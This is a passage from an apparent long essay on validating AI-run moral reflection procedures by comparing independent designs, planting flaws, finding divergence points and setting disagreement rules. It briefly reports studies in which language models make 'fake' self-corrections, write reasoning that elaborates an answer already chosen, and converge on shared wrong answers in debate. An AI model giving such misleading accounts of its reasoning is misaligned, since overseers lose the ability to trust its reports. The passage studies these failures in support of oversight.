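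Parfit tried to answer the objection by disputing the evolutionary account of moral beliefs. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell calls this a mistake because, if moral facts cause nothing, the difficulty arises whatever causes the beliefs. Parfit replied in his third volume that we cannot make such a blanket assumption about all possible causes. The dispute means that reviewers may not be able to show that a procedure responds to moral truth just by ruling out an evolutionary bias.

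The strongest evidence that agreement reflects truth would be agreement on a view that the suspected common causes push people away from. Huemer claims that the spread of what he calls liberalism is such a case. By liberalism he means respect for the equality and dignity of persons and opposition to needless violence, and people in nearly every country have moved towards it over several centuries. Every country has now outlawed slavery. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are today.

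Huemer argues that evolution and traditional culture would lead people to think that their own group is superior and that conquest is glorious, but liberal beliefs reject both ideas. He adds that natural selection works too slowly to explain the change, since openly racist laws were respectable in parts of the United States until the 1960s. He compares ethics to the sciences, in which early societies held many different beliefs and later ones gradually came to agree. The changes in attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage also fit one coherent outlook, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that the outlook is correct.

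Critics can explain much of this without appealing to moral truth. The changes influenced one another: campaigners against slavery influenced campaigners for women's rights, and one independence movement inspired another. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, so its wide acceptance does not count as dozens of separate discoveries. Industrial economies also gave people an alternative to slave labour. Good arguments against slavery existed long before abolition succeeded, which suggests that new economic conditions mattered as well as new insight. Once people had accepted equality in one case, they could extend it to others by treating like cases alike.

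In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes tests to tell these explanations apart. If people are learning moral truths, their beliefs should change fastest when they gain the most relevant experience or do the most thinking. They should also learn from each other, so learning might explain a change in the world's average opinion but not the lasting differences between countries. Finally, their beliefs should move unpredictably, because a perfectly rational person who expected to become more liberal would do so at once. A steady trend is therefore a sign of something other than rational learning.

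Hanson thinks wealth fits the data better. One of the two main dimensions along which national values differ is closely related to average income. Countries move along this dimension as they grow richer, and a country that suddenly becomes much richer moves unusually far. Yet within a country, richer people do not hold these values more than poorer people do. He also doubts that opinions have converged, since everyone's opinions can shift in the same direction and remain just as far apart.

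The test based on steady trends assumes ideal reasoners, which weakens it as an objection to Huemer. He believes that people overcome their biases slowly and with difficulty, and slow learners can move in a predictable direction for centuries. The link with wealth is harder for him to dismiss. Wealth might help people learn by paying for schools and travel, but then we would expect richer individuals, who usually have more of both, to hold these values more strongly than their neighbours. Huemer has a good argument against a purely evolutionary explanation, but a much weaker one against an explanation based on changes in how whole societies live.

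Michael Smith made a related argument in 1994: moral debate has tended to produce agreement in the past, so fully rational and informed people would probably settle today's disputes too. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that past agreement may have had causes unrelated to good reasons. A realist would therefore need separate evidence that good reasons produced it.

### Evidence that could separate them

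Designers who suspect that wealth is responsible for a reflection procedure's answer can vary the procedure to check, whereas historians cannot rerun the last three centuries with a poorer Europe. The designers could build two versions of B, one with members who have spent their lives in rich surroundings and one with members who have spent theirs in poor surroundings, and present both with the same arguments. The two assemblies should move closer together as the debate goes on if their members are responding to reasons, and stay apart if wealth is responsible for the answer.

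Conformity is fairly easy to test. Members of an assembly can write down their judgments in private before they meet, and again after hearing the arguments but before seeing anyone else's vote. If they agree only after seeing each other's votes, their agreement provides little more evidence than the first speaker's judgment alone.

Reviewers could also write down in advance which answer each suspected cause would favour. Suppose they fear that living people will neglect those who might never exist, a bias that would favour answering no to the population question. Three yes answers would then count against that explanation, just as liberal beliefs count against an evolved preference for one's own group. They would not rule out a different bias that favours yes, such as admiration for large families.

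A shared evolutionary history is much harder to remove, because every human participant has it. Agreement with minds of a different origin would be better evidence, but even that could have a common cause other than moral truth. For example, a society that cares only about making paperclips and one that cares only about making staples would probably both forbid theft, because theft interferes with making anything. Their agreement would show that the rule is useful to societies with many different goals.

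A shared evolutionary history is mainly a worry for realists. If A's target is what this woman would value, her evolved attachments may be part of the answer, so a subjectivist can accept that evolution explains much of the agreement and still trust it. But pressure to conform would still be a flaw if she would reject its influence once she recognized it.

### Varying assumptions and designers

Changing one assumption at a time, as in rebuilding B with different books, is the most direct way to expose a hidden flaw. But this method can fail when two flaws support the same answer. Suppose the faulty experiment and a popular book would each be enough to persuade B's assembly. Removing either one leaves the answer at yes, so reviewers may conclude that neither matters. They would have to remove both at once to see the effect, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten assumptions with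 two settings each need only eleven runs if designers change them one at a time, but 1,024 if they try every combination.

Designers from different traditions can help expose assumptions that nobody inside one tradition would think to question. A team of Buddhist scholars might ask why the procedures treat a life as belonging to a single lasting self. But separate traditions can share a serious error, as they did in accepting slavery, and modern experts from different countries may have had similar training. More varied designs are also more likely to have different targets, which makes their disagreements harder to interpret.

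### Planted flaws

Reviewers can measure how well comparison works by planting flaws, as software testers sometimes do. They might add a false statement to A's briefing, run A again, and see whether its answer now differs from B's and C's. They would also need runs without the planted flaw as a baseline, because sound procedures often disagree anyway.

Suppose researchers plant 20 false statements one at a time, each serious enough to change A's answer, and 16 of them cause a divergence. Their best estimate is that comparison exposes 80% of flaws of this kind, but with 20 trials the true figure could easily be from 56% to 94%.

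The more useful test is to plant the same statement in all three briefings. Reviewers know what the procedures returned without it, so they can recognize a change even if all the answers change together. If 15 statements alter at least one answer and only 3 of them cause a divergence, comparison has missed the other 12. Reviewers could use such a result to judge how weak agreement between the procedures is as evidence against false beliefs that every procedure receives.

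If a planted flaw doesn't change procedure A's answer, the altered statement may have been irrelevant. But if A returns yes however drastically reviewers alter its evidence, the answer probably doesn't depend on that evidence.

Software testers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If they find 16 of 20 planted faults and 8 real ones, they may estimate that there were about 10 real faults, 2 of them still hidden. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for software and more doubtful for reflection. Designers can plant only flaws they can imagine, and a moral blind spot is by definition something they have not noticed. A team in ancient Athens could have planted a false report about a battle, but it probably would not have planted the belief that slavery is acceptable, because it would not have thought the belief false.

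### Questions with known answers

Tests with an answer key have an advantage over every other remedy here because they check the procedures against something outside them. If A, B and C all give the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, the key exposes an error that comparing the three would miss.

Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a procedure, at least if its answers about values depend on the ability the test measures. For example, an assembly that misreads simple statistics should not decide how to weigh a one-in-a-million risk to future people.

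Success means less, partly because a test detects only the flaws that affect its questions. An inability to care about large numbers of people might do no harm in geometry but ruin every answer about population. People also have much less at stake in geometry, so wishful thinking and loyalty to their own group are unlikely to bias their answers. And others can usually find the step where a false proof fails, while a mistaken moral intuition may go uncorrected.

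Realists disagree about how serious this is. Physical facts affect instruments and observers, which explains how careful researchers can come to know those facts. If moral facts affect nothing, that explanation isn't available in ethics. Huemer replies that mathematics is the better comparison, since he thinks people know some moral truths the way they know mathematical ones, by thinking about them. If he is right, success in mathematics is at least some evidence of ability in ethics, although Bentham's Bulldog's point about starting intuitions would still apply.

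A more relevant test would use moral questions that people now regard as settled. Designers could give A, B and C only the beliefs and evidence available in 1700 and see whether they come to reject slavery. This would judge the procedures against present-day opinion, so it would reward those that reach our conclusions, including any that are mistaken. Modern beliefs could also influence the result, since an AI model that plays the part of an eighteenth-century assembly may already have learned from modern writing that slavery is wrong. Designers who keep adjusting the procedures until they pass will end up with ones that suit this particular question.

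If the target is what a person or a population would value, designers can check some predictions directly. They could have A predict what the woman will think after a real year of study, then ask her at the end of it. They could also compare a simulated assembly with a real one that hears the same evidence. A procedure that failed at this would hardly deserve trust over longer periods, but success would show only that it can predict a year of ordinary reflection. In that year, the woman would not meet most of the arguments and experiences that could change her mind over a thousand years.

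## What to do when the procedures disagree

If A answers yes to the population question and B answers no, the cause could be a faulty briefing, a difference in target, an early accident or chance. Each calls for a different response. Reviewers should correct a faulty briefing, but if A and B have different targets, there may be nothing to correct, so it makes sense to look for the cause before choosing an answer. Reviewers can borrow four tests from debugging and experimental design, though nobody has yet tried them on a full reflection procedure.

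### Running each procedure again

Every design leaves some details to chance, such as who joins the assembly and who speaks first. Reviewers can vary these details by running each procedure ten times with different random starts. If A answers yes in nine runs and B answers no in eight, their designs probably differ in some way that affects the answer. Two procedures with the same chance of answering yes would differ this much only about once in 180 comparisons. If each procedure's answers split about evenly, chance or path dependence better explains the disagreement, and another pair of runs might well have agreed.

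If a procedure produces a yes in 70% of runs over the long term, about 15% of ten-run samples will still contain five or fewer yeses, so an even split in ten runs is a reason to do more.

Sorting the runs helps separate path dependence from other accidents. Suppose B splits ten to ten between yes and no over twenty runs, and its assembly heard economists first in half of them and philosophers first in the other half. If nine of the ten economists-first runs returned yes and only one of the philosophers-first runs did, the order of speakers explains the split. If both groups split evenly, the cause is something else, such as who was in the assembly.

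Consistent answers can still be wrong, and procedures A and B may consistently disagree because they have different targets rather than because of an error.

### Finding where the reasoning parts

Each program in Knight and Leveson's experiment reported 241 results, but only the decision whether to launch mattered. If two programs disagreed about launching, the other results could show which condition they had evaluated differently. Designers of reflection procedures could similarly have every procedure produce answers to some smaller questions on the way to its conclusion.

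| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a happy life good for the person who lives it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does someone who never exists miss out on anything? | No | No |
| Can an outcome be better if it is better for nobody who would exist anyway? | Yes | No |
| Is creating additional happy lives good in itself? | Yes | No |

In this invented record, A and B first disagree on the third question, so reviewers can focus on how each procedure answered it. Perhaps the woman in A considered a thought experiment about an empty universe that B's assembly never heard.

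If the record is long, reviewers can compare the procedures at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the divergence, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 steps. This method can miss the first divergence if the procedures diverge, agree again and then diverge a second time.

Language models may be able to help with the search. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) asked a small model to find the earliest wrong step in arithmetic chains and solutions to equations, each containing one planted error. The model sometimes named the right step and sometimes a later one. But everyone agrees on what counts as an arithmetic error, whereas the step where A and B diverge may contain no error. Both procedures may also have accepted an error before that step. If people who never exist do miss out on something, A and B both went wrong at the second question,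 and this test would send reviewers to the wrong place.

### Swapping parts between procedures

If A and B used different briefings, reviewers can give A's briefing to an assembly and B's to the woman. Together with the original versions, this makes four combinations. The table shows three of the patterns reviewers might find.

| | The briefing is responsible | The method is responsible | Only one combination gives yes |
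|---|---|---|---|
| Woman alone, A's briefing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman alone, B's briefing | No | Yes | No |
| Assembly, A's briefing | Yes | No | No |
| Assembly, B's briefing | No | No | No |

The last column shows why reviewers should swap in both directions. If they only swapped one way, by giving B's briefing to the woman, they would see her answer change to no and blame the briefing. The assembly returns no with either briefing, so whether people think alone or debate also affects the answer.

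Swapping a part between the procedures identifies whether that part is responsible for the divergence, but not which version of it is better. Reviewers can check the factual claims in a briefing, but they have no equally simple way to choose between two methods. Some parts, such as a rule for combining votes, belong to the target, so swapping them changes the question. Some parts also have no counterpart in the other procedure. For example, a woman thinking alone needs no voting rule.

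### Asking each side whether it made a mistake

Reviewers could also show A's reasoning to B's assembly and B's reasoning to the woman, then ask whether either side now thinks it made a mistake. The most useful reply would identify something reviewers can check. For example, the assembly might say that it had misread a survey, and reviewers could check the survey. The woman might instead reply that the assembly had reasoned well about what the public values but that she had been asked about her own values, which would suggest that the two procedures had different targets.

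People often see the other side's reasons and still concede nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a project that brought together subject experts and highly successful forecasters to estimate risks such as nuclear war. The participants could talk to one another and win cash prizes for accuracy. They were meant to converge on good predictions but did not. So reviewers can't conclude that neither side made a mistake just because neither admits one.

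An AI model's admission can also be misleading. *FoE* (2026), a study of errors in reasoning models, distinguishes true corrections from refusals to correct and from "fake" corrections, which it calls the most insidious. Models may also change their answers before they have thought about the reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again. In some runs, they made a model choose an answer right after it read the other responses, before it wrote any reasoning. When one model, Qwen3.5-9B, eventually changed its answer, this early choice already matched the new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when copies reconsidered without seeing each other's responses. Much of the reasoning that a model wrote after reading the other responses therefore seems to have elaborated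 a choice it had already made.

Reviewers can guard against this by testing how easily each side changes its answer. Suppose A admits a mistake in eight of ten runs after reading B's reasoning, but also in seven of ten after reading a deliberately bad argument for "no". Its admissions are then almost worthless as evidence that it was wrong. Reviewers should also remove any description of where the reasoning came from, because Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record affected a message's influence.

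### Majority votes and judges

After these tests, reviewers may still have to make a decision about other planets with a yes from A and a no from B. They could take a majority vote, which yes would win by two to one because C's qualified yes is compatible with A's yes.

A vote is a good idea only if each procedure is right more often than not and the majority does not share a flaw. The result also depends on which designs people chose to build, since two more assemblies like B could change the majority to no. AI researchers have found it hard to get the right answer out of a disagreement. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) analyzes 100 failed debates between AI agents. In 17 of them, the correct answer came up but the method for choosing a final answer did not select it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a study of when to overrule a majority of agents, notes that debate can expose errors but also suppress a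 correct minority.

Another option is to have a further procedure, D, read the records of A and B and choose between them. The disagreement shows where D is needed, and the records give it arguments to consider, but the result is only as reliable as D's judgment. D may also do worse than usual, because A and B will tend to disagree on hard questions. And if D's designers relied on the same misleading books as A's designers, D may side with A because it makes the same mistake.

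### Who checks the judge

Because D can be wrong, reviewers might want E to check D, and then F to check E. Carlsmith ran into the same regress when he imagined copies of a person checking other copies.

He worried about processes whose output defines what is valuable. Someone who only wants a process that is better than their present judgment can stop when the likely benefit of another check no longer justifies the effort.

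Adding judges soon stops helping much if they can all share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all available judges share a flaw that hides a particular error. Otherwise, each judge independently misses the error 30% of the time. Overall, one judge misses it 37% of the time, two judges both miss it 18% of the time, three 12%, and four 11%, and adding more judges can't bring this below 10%.

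Yudkowsky proposed a general safety rule that you should not trust anything until you have seen that it works better than you do. This rule would make it harder to appoint a judge. Before setting an AI design irrevocably in motion, he would want to verify that the AI was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether the design worked sensibly. Nobody can verify this directly for a judge of contested moral questions, because there is no answer key. But reviewers can give a judge narrower tasks, such as finding false statements in a briefing or checking whether an assembly followed its own rules, and plant some faults to see how many it finds.

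A human judge might be tempted to replace an unwelcome answer, which is one reason to limit the Last Judge to "proceed" or "stop". Arbital also proposes that the programmers learn nothing more after a "stop", and even describes a hypothetical in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the verdict is "stop". Without knowing what the judge rejected, the programmers can't design the next attempt around the judge's tastes, but they also lack the information they would need to find the fault.

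### Longer reflection, common ground and compromise

Reviewers could let both procedures run longer. This assumes they disagree because at least one stopped too early. The trend in their answers would give some idea of whether that is true. If A's confidence in yes falls from 90% to 80% to 70% over a century while support for yes in B rises from 20% to 40% to 60%, it is reasonable to wait.

But longer reflection may increase the disagreement. The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that people with very different ideologies, such as a fundamentalist Christian and a Marxist, may behave similarly in everyday life, but that the world each would create with complete power could seem like hell to the other. On this view, the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the less likely they are to agree. One reply to the post is that extrapolated people would mostly judge concrete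 situations they would live in, which might reduce the effect of ideology.

A model may also check its work less and less as it keeps thinking. *FoE* found that AI models removed very few of their errors by reflecting on them. One model reflected 62.5% less often in its last attempt at a solution than in its first.

Another response, suggested by CEV's rule of acting only where wishes cohere, is to act only on conclusions that A, B and C share. These might include, for example, that nobody should create miserable lives and that settlers should have enough resources. This works only if the shared conclusions are sound and cover enough to be useful. A flaw common to all three procedures could make those conclusions unsound, and agreement about misery would not settle how many happy people to create. Leaving that question open is not neutral, either. If nobody settles the other planets because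 A and B disagree, the result is close to what someone who accepted B's answer might have chosen.

Procedures may agree more about how options compare than about which option is best. Procedure A might want 100 planets settled, B none and C 40, yet all three might prefer any of these plans to one that people drew up in a hurry. Similarly, Carlsmith says that even if his possible idealized selves disagree, he may have reason to prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection.

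Reviewers could also divide the planets, setting aside 50 for large new populations and leaving 50 almost empty. This works best if each side values its own share and doesn't mind what happens to the rest. A bargain might do better than an equal split, because B's verdict is only that extra lives have no value in themselves, not that they are bad. B's side might accept 90 settled planets in return for more help for people who already exist.

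Compromise makes less sense when the disagreement is about a fact. Arbital gives the example of two scientists, one who thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who thinks it is a million times less. A compromise figure would satisfy neither. If there is a moral truth about how much extra lives count, the midpoint between A and B may similarly be a figure that both have good reason to reject. A comment on Arbital's page adds that dividing resources is harder when people care about the whole world and not only their own lives. People who think the empty planets are a terrible loss, for example, will not be satisfied with half.

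A division may also be hard to undo. For this reason, Yudkowsky objected to starting with an AI that grants each individual's wishes separately. He thought people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in the rules for dividing things up would be permanent. Giving A's side and B's side half the planets each would carry the same risk if both sides then became independent powers.

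### Stopping when the procedures differ

Postponing an irreversible choice doesn't require deciding which procedure is right. Knight and Leveson describe two engineering systems that work similarly. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that help the aircraft fly slowly. The system continuously compares their outputs, and if they differ by more than a set threshold, it disconnects after a preset delay. This is safe without identifying the faulty program because the crew can fly and land using backup procedures. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs for tasks such as controlling signals, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

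Both systems can respond safely to disagreement because their engineers had already found a safe state. Stopping a train may delay it, but keeps it from running into another train. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the A310 has a more limited safe state, in which it loses automatic control of its flaps but keeps flying. Neither system is protected if both of its programs make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson cite a report that engineers had found common faults in about half of the practical redundant software systems in Europe.

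The A310 is a better model for reflection than the railway. Humanity can't suspend everything while it settles its values, but it could leave one decision open and carry on with the rest. If procedures A and B disagree about population, people might put off dividing up the other planets while they continue to cure diseases and reduce the risk of war. The equivalent of the preset delay is to run the procedures again and treat a divergence as an alarm only if it persists.

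Even a limited pause can do harm, some of it perhaps irreversible. Yudkowsky, whose proposed AI would shut down if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, also warned that many careless developers might be working on powerful AI, and that improving computers kept making their task easier. If a careless rival carries on, shutting down a project is much less safe than stopping a train at a red signal. Delaying the settlement of other planets is similarly unsafe if another group settles them in the meantime.

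Whether to wait depends partly on the risk of losing the choice in the meantime. Suppose that acting now gives a 50% chance of choosing correctly and that a century of further work would raise this to 70%. If the risk that a disaster or a rival removes the choice is 0.1% a year, waiting gives a 63% chance of still having the choice and making it correctly, which is better than acting now. If the risk is 0.5% a year, that chance falls to 42%, and acting now is better. This helps explain why supporters of a long reflection want to reduce the risk of destruction first. The calculation leaves out any good that people would lose during the delay and the possibility that further work brings no improvement.

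It also treats the choice as all or nothing. People could, for example, settle two planets and study the results while leaving the other 98 untouched. This may be the closest thing to a safe state, although the first settlers might demand the rest, and no one could decently undo the settlements once people lived there.

### Ways to spoil the signal

Reviewers who want an answer may remove the disagreement without resolving it, most obviously by adjusting the designs until they agree. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence that the answer is right. If A and B are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, with independent errors, an answer they agree on at the first attempt is right 84% of the time, as before. If B's team rebuilds B after every disagreement, and each new version is independently right 70% of the time, an answer they agree on within three attempts is right 78% of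 the time. With up to twelve attempts, the figure falls to 70%, about the same as using A alone.

Correcting a false statement in B's briefing is not tuning of this kind, provided that reviewers would also have corrected it if B had agreed with A. To meet this condition, they can examine A as closely as B and audit some questions on which the two agree. If they examine only disagreements, they will miss the faults that lead A and B to the same mistake. They should also record how many versions they tried, so that others can discount the agreement accordingly.

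Reviewers can create false agreement by dropping procedures that give unwelcome answers. If five procedures answer a yes/no question, at least three must give the same answer, so someone who discards the rest can always report that three separately designed procedures agree. Reviewers may have a good reason to exclude a procedure, such as a recording failure, but they should be able to state that reason without mentioning the procedure's answer.

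A subtler method is to redefine the question after seeing the results. Reviewers could decide that B's "no" meant "not at public expense", which is compatible with A's "yes". They might be right, and they can check by running both procedures again from scratch on whether extra lives are good in themselves, leaving aside who pays. If B still returns "no", the reinterpretation was wrong.

### Letting the procedures communicate

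If A and B could exchange arguments, they might correct each other's mistakes, but their later agreement would be weaker evidence. Batra and colleagues measured both effects with three language models and 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. They compared debates between three copies of a model with a control in which three copies reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses.

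On questions with reference answers, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote among independent copies for two of the models, while the gain for the third was smaller and statistically inconclusive. But all three copies of a model gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. In longer debates, the three copies eventually provided roughly as much independent information as one.

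Someone who needs the best available answer might accept that trade-off, but it is a bad one for someone who wants a warning, because every unanimous wrong answer is a missed error. The copies had the same training, so they had little independence to lose. A and B might start out more independent, in which case they would have more to teach each other and more independence to lose.

Other experiments suggest that using different models does not solve the problem. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that accuracy often declined over rounds of debate, and that groups of different models frequently converged on wrong answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), majority pressure made agents less likely to correct mistakes independently. *M3MAD-Bench* attributed 65 of its 100 failed debates to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions, but the sample included only failures,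 so it can't show how often debate fails.

Reviewers can get some of the benefits of communication between the procedures without losing the warning that disagreement provides. They should record and compare the answers of A and B first, then let copies of the two procedures exchange information while the originals stay isolated for further tests. Suppose A's answer is initially yes and B's is no, but after the exchange both copies answer yes. Reviewers should report the initial disagreement along with the later agreement, and trust the change more if B's copy identifies a specific mistake that they can confirm.

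### Fixing the comparison rule in advance

It is much easier to be fair about what counts as a disagreement before anyone has seen the answers. Arbital describes two scientists who cannot agree on the mass of an electron but might still agree to let an AI work it out by standard rules of evidence, and notes that this is easier if the AI has not yet produced an answer or does not reveal it. The people responsible for A and B could similarly agree on how to compare the two procedures while each side still hopes to be right.

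Knight and Leveson fixed part of their comparison beforehand because, in an earlier experiment with the same problem, rounding differences had made some programs appear to have failed. They gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers and told them to use it throughout. This reduced false alarms, but a fault in the shared function could have affected every program. A shared translation of A's and B's answers into common terms would involve the same trade-off.

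For the population question, the rule might require ten runs of each procedure, all with the same wording, and flag a disagreement if the numbers of yeses differ by five or more. Two procedures that answered at random would be flagged only about 4% of the time. Nine yeses from A and two from B, a difference of seven, would be flagged. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more real differences, so the designers should choose it according to how harmful a mistake would be.

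The rule should also specify who investigates an alarm, which choices have to wait, and for how long. Without a time limit, anyone who benefits from delay has a reason to keep the disagreement going. If there is a limit, the rule has to set a fallback for when it expires, and a side that likes the fallback has a reason to hold out until then. Choosing a fallback that neither side much wants, such as settling only a few planets, would partly fix this.

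The rule may still turn out to be bad. For example, the answers may make it clear that the wording confused both procedures. Reviewers should then write a better rule and apply it to new runs whose answers nobody has seen.
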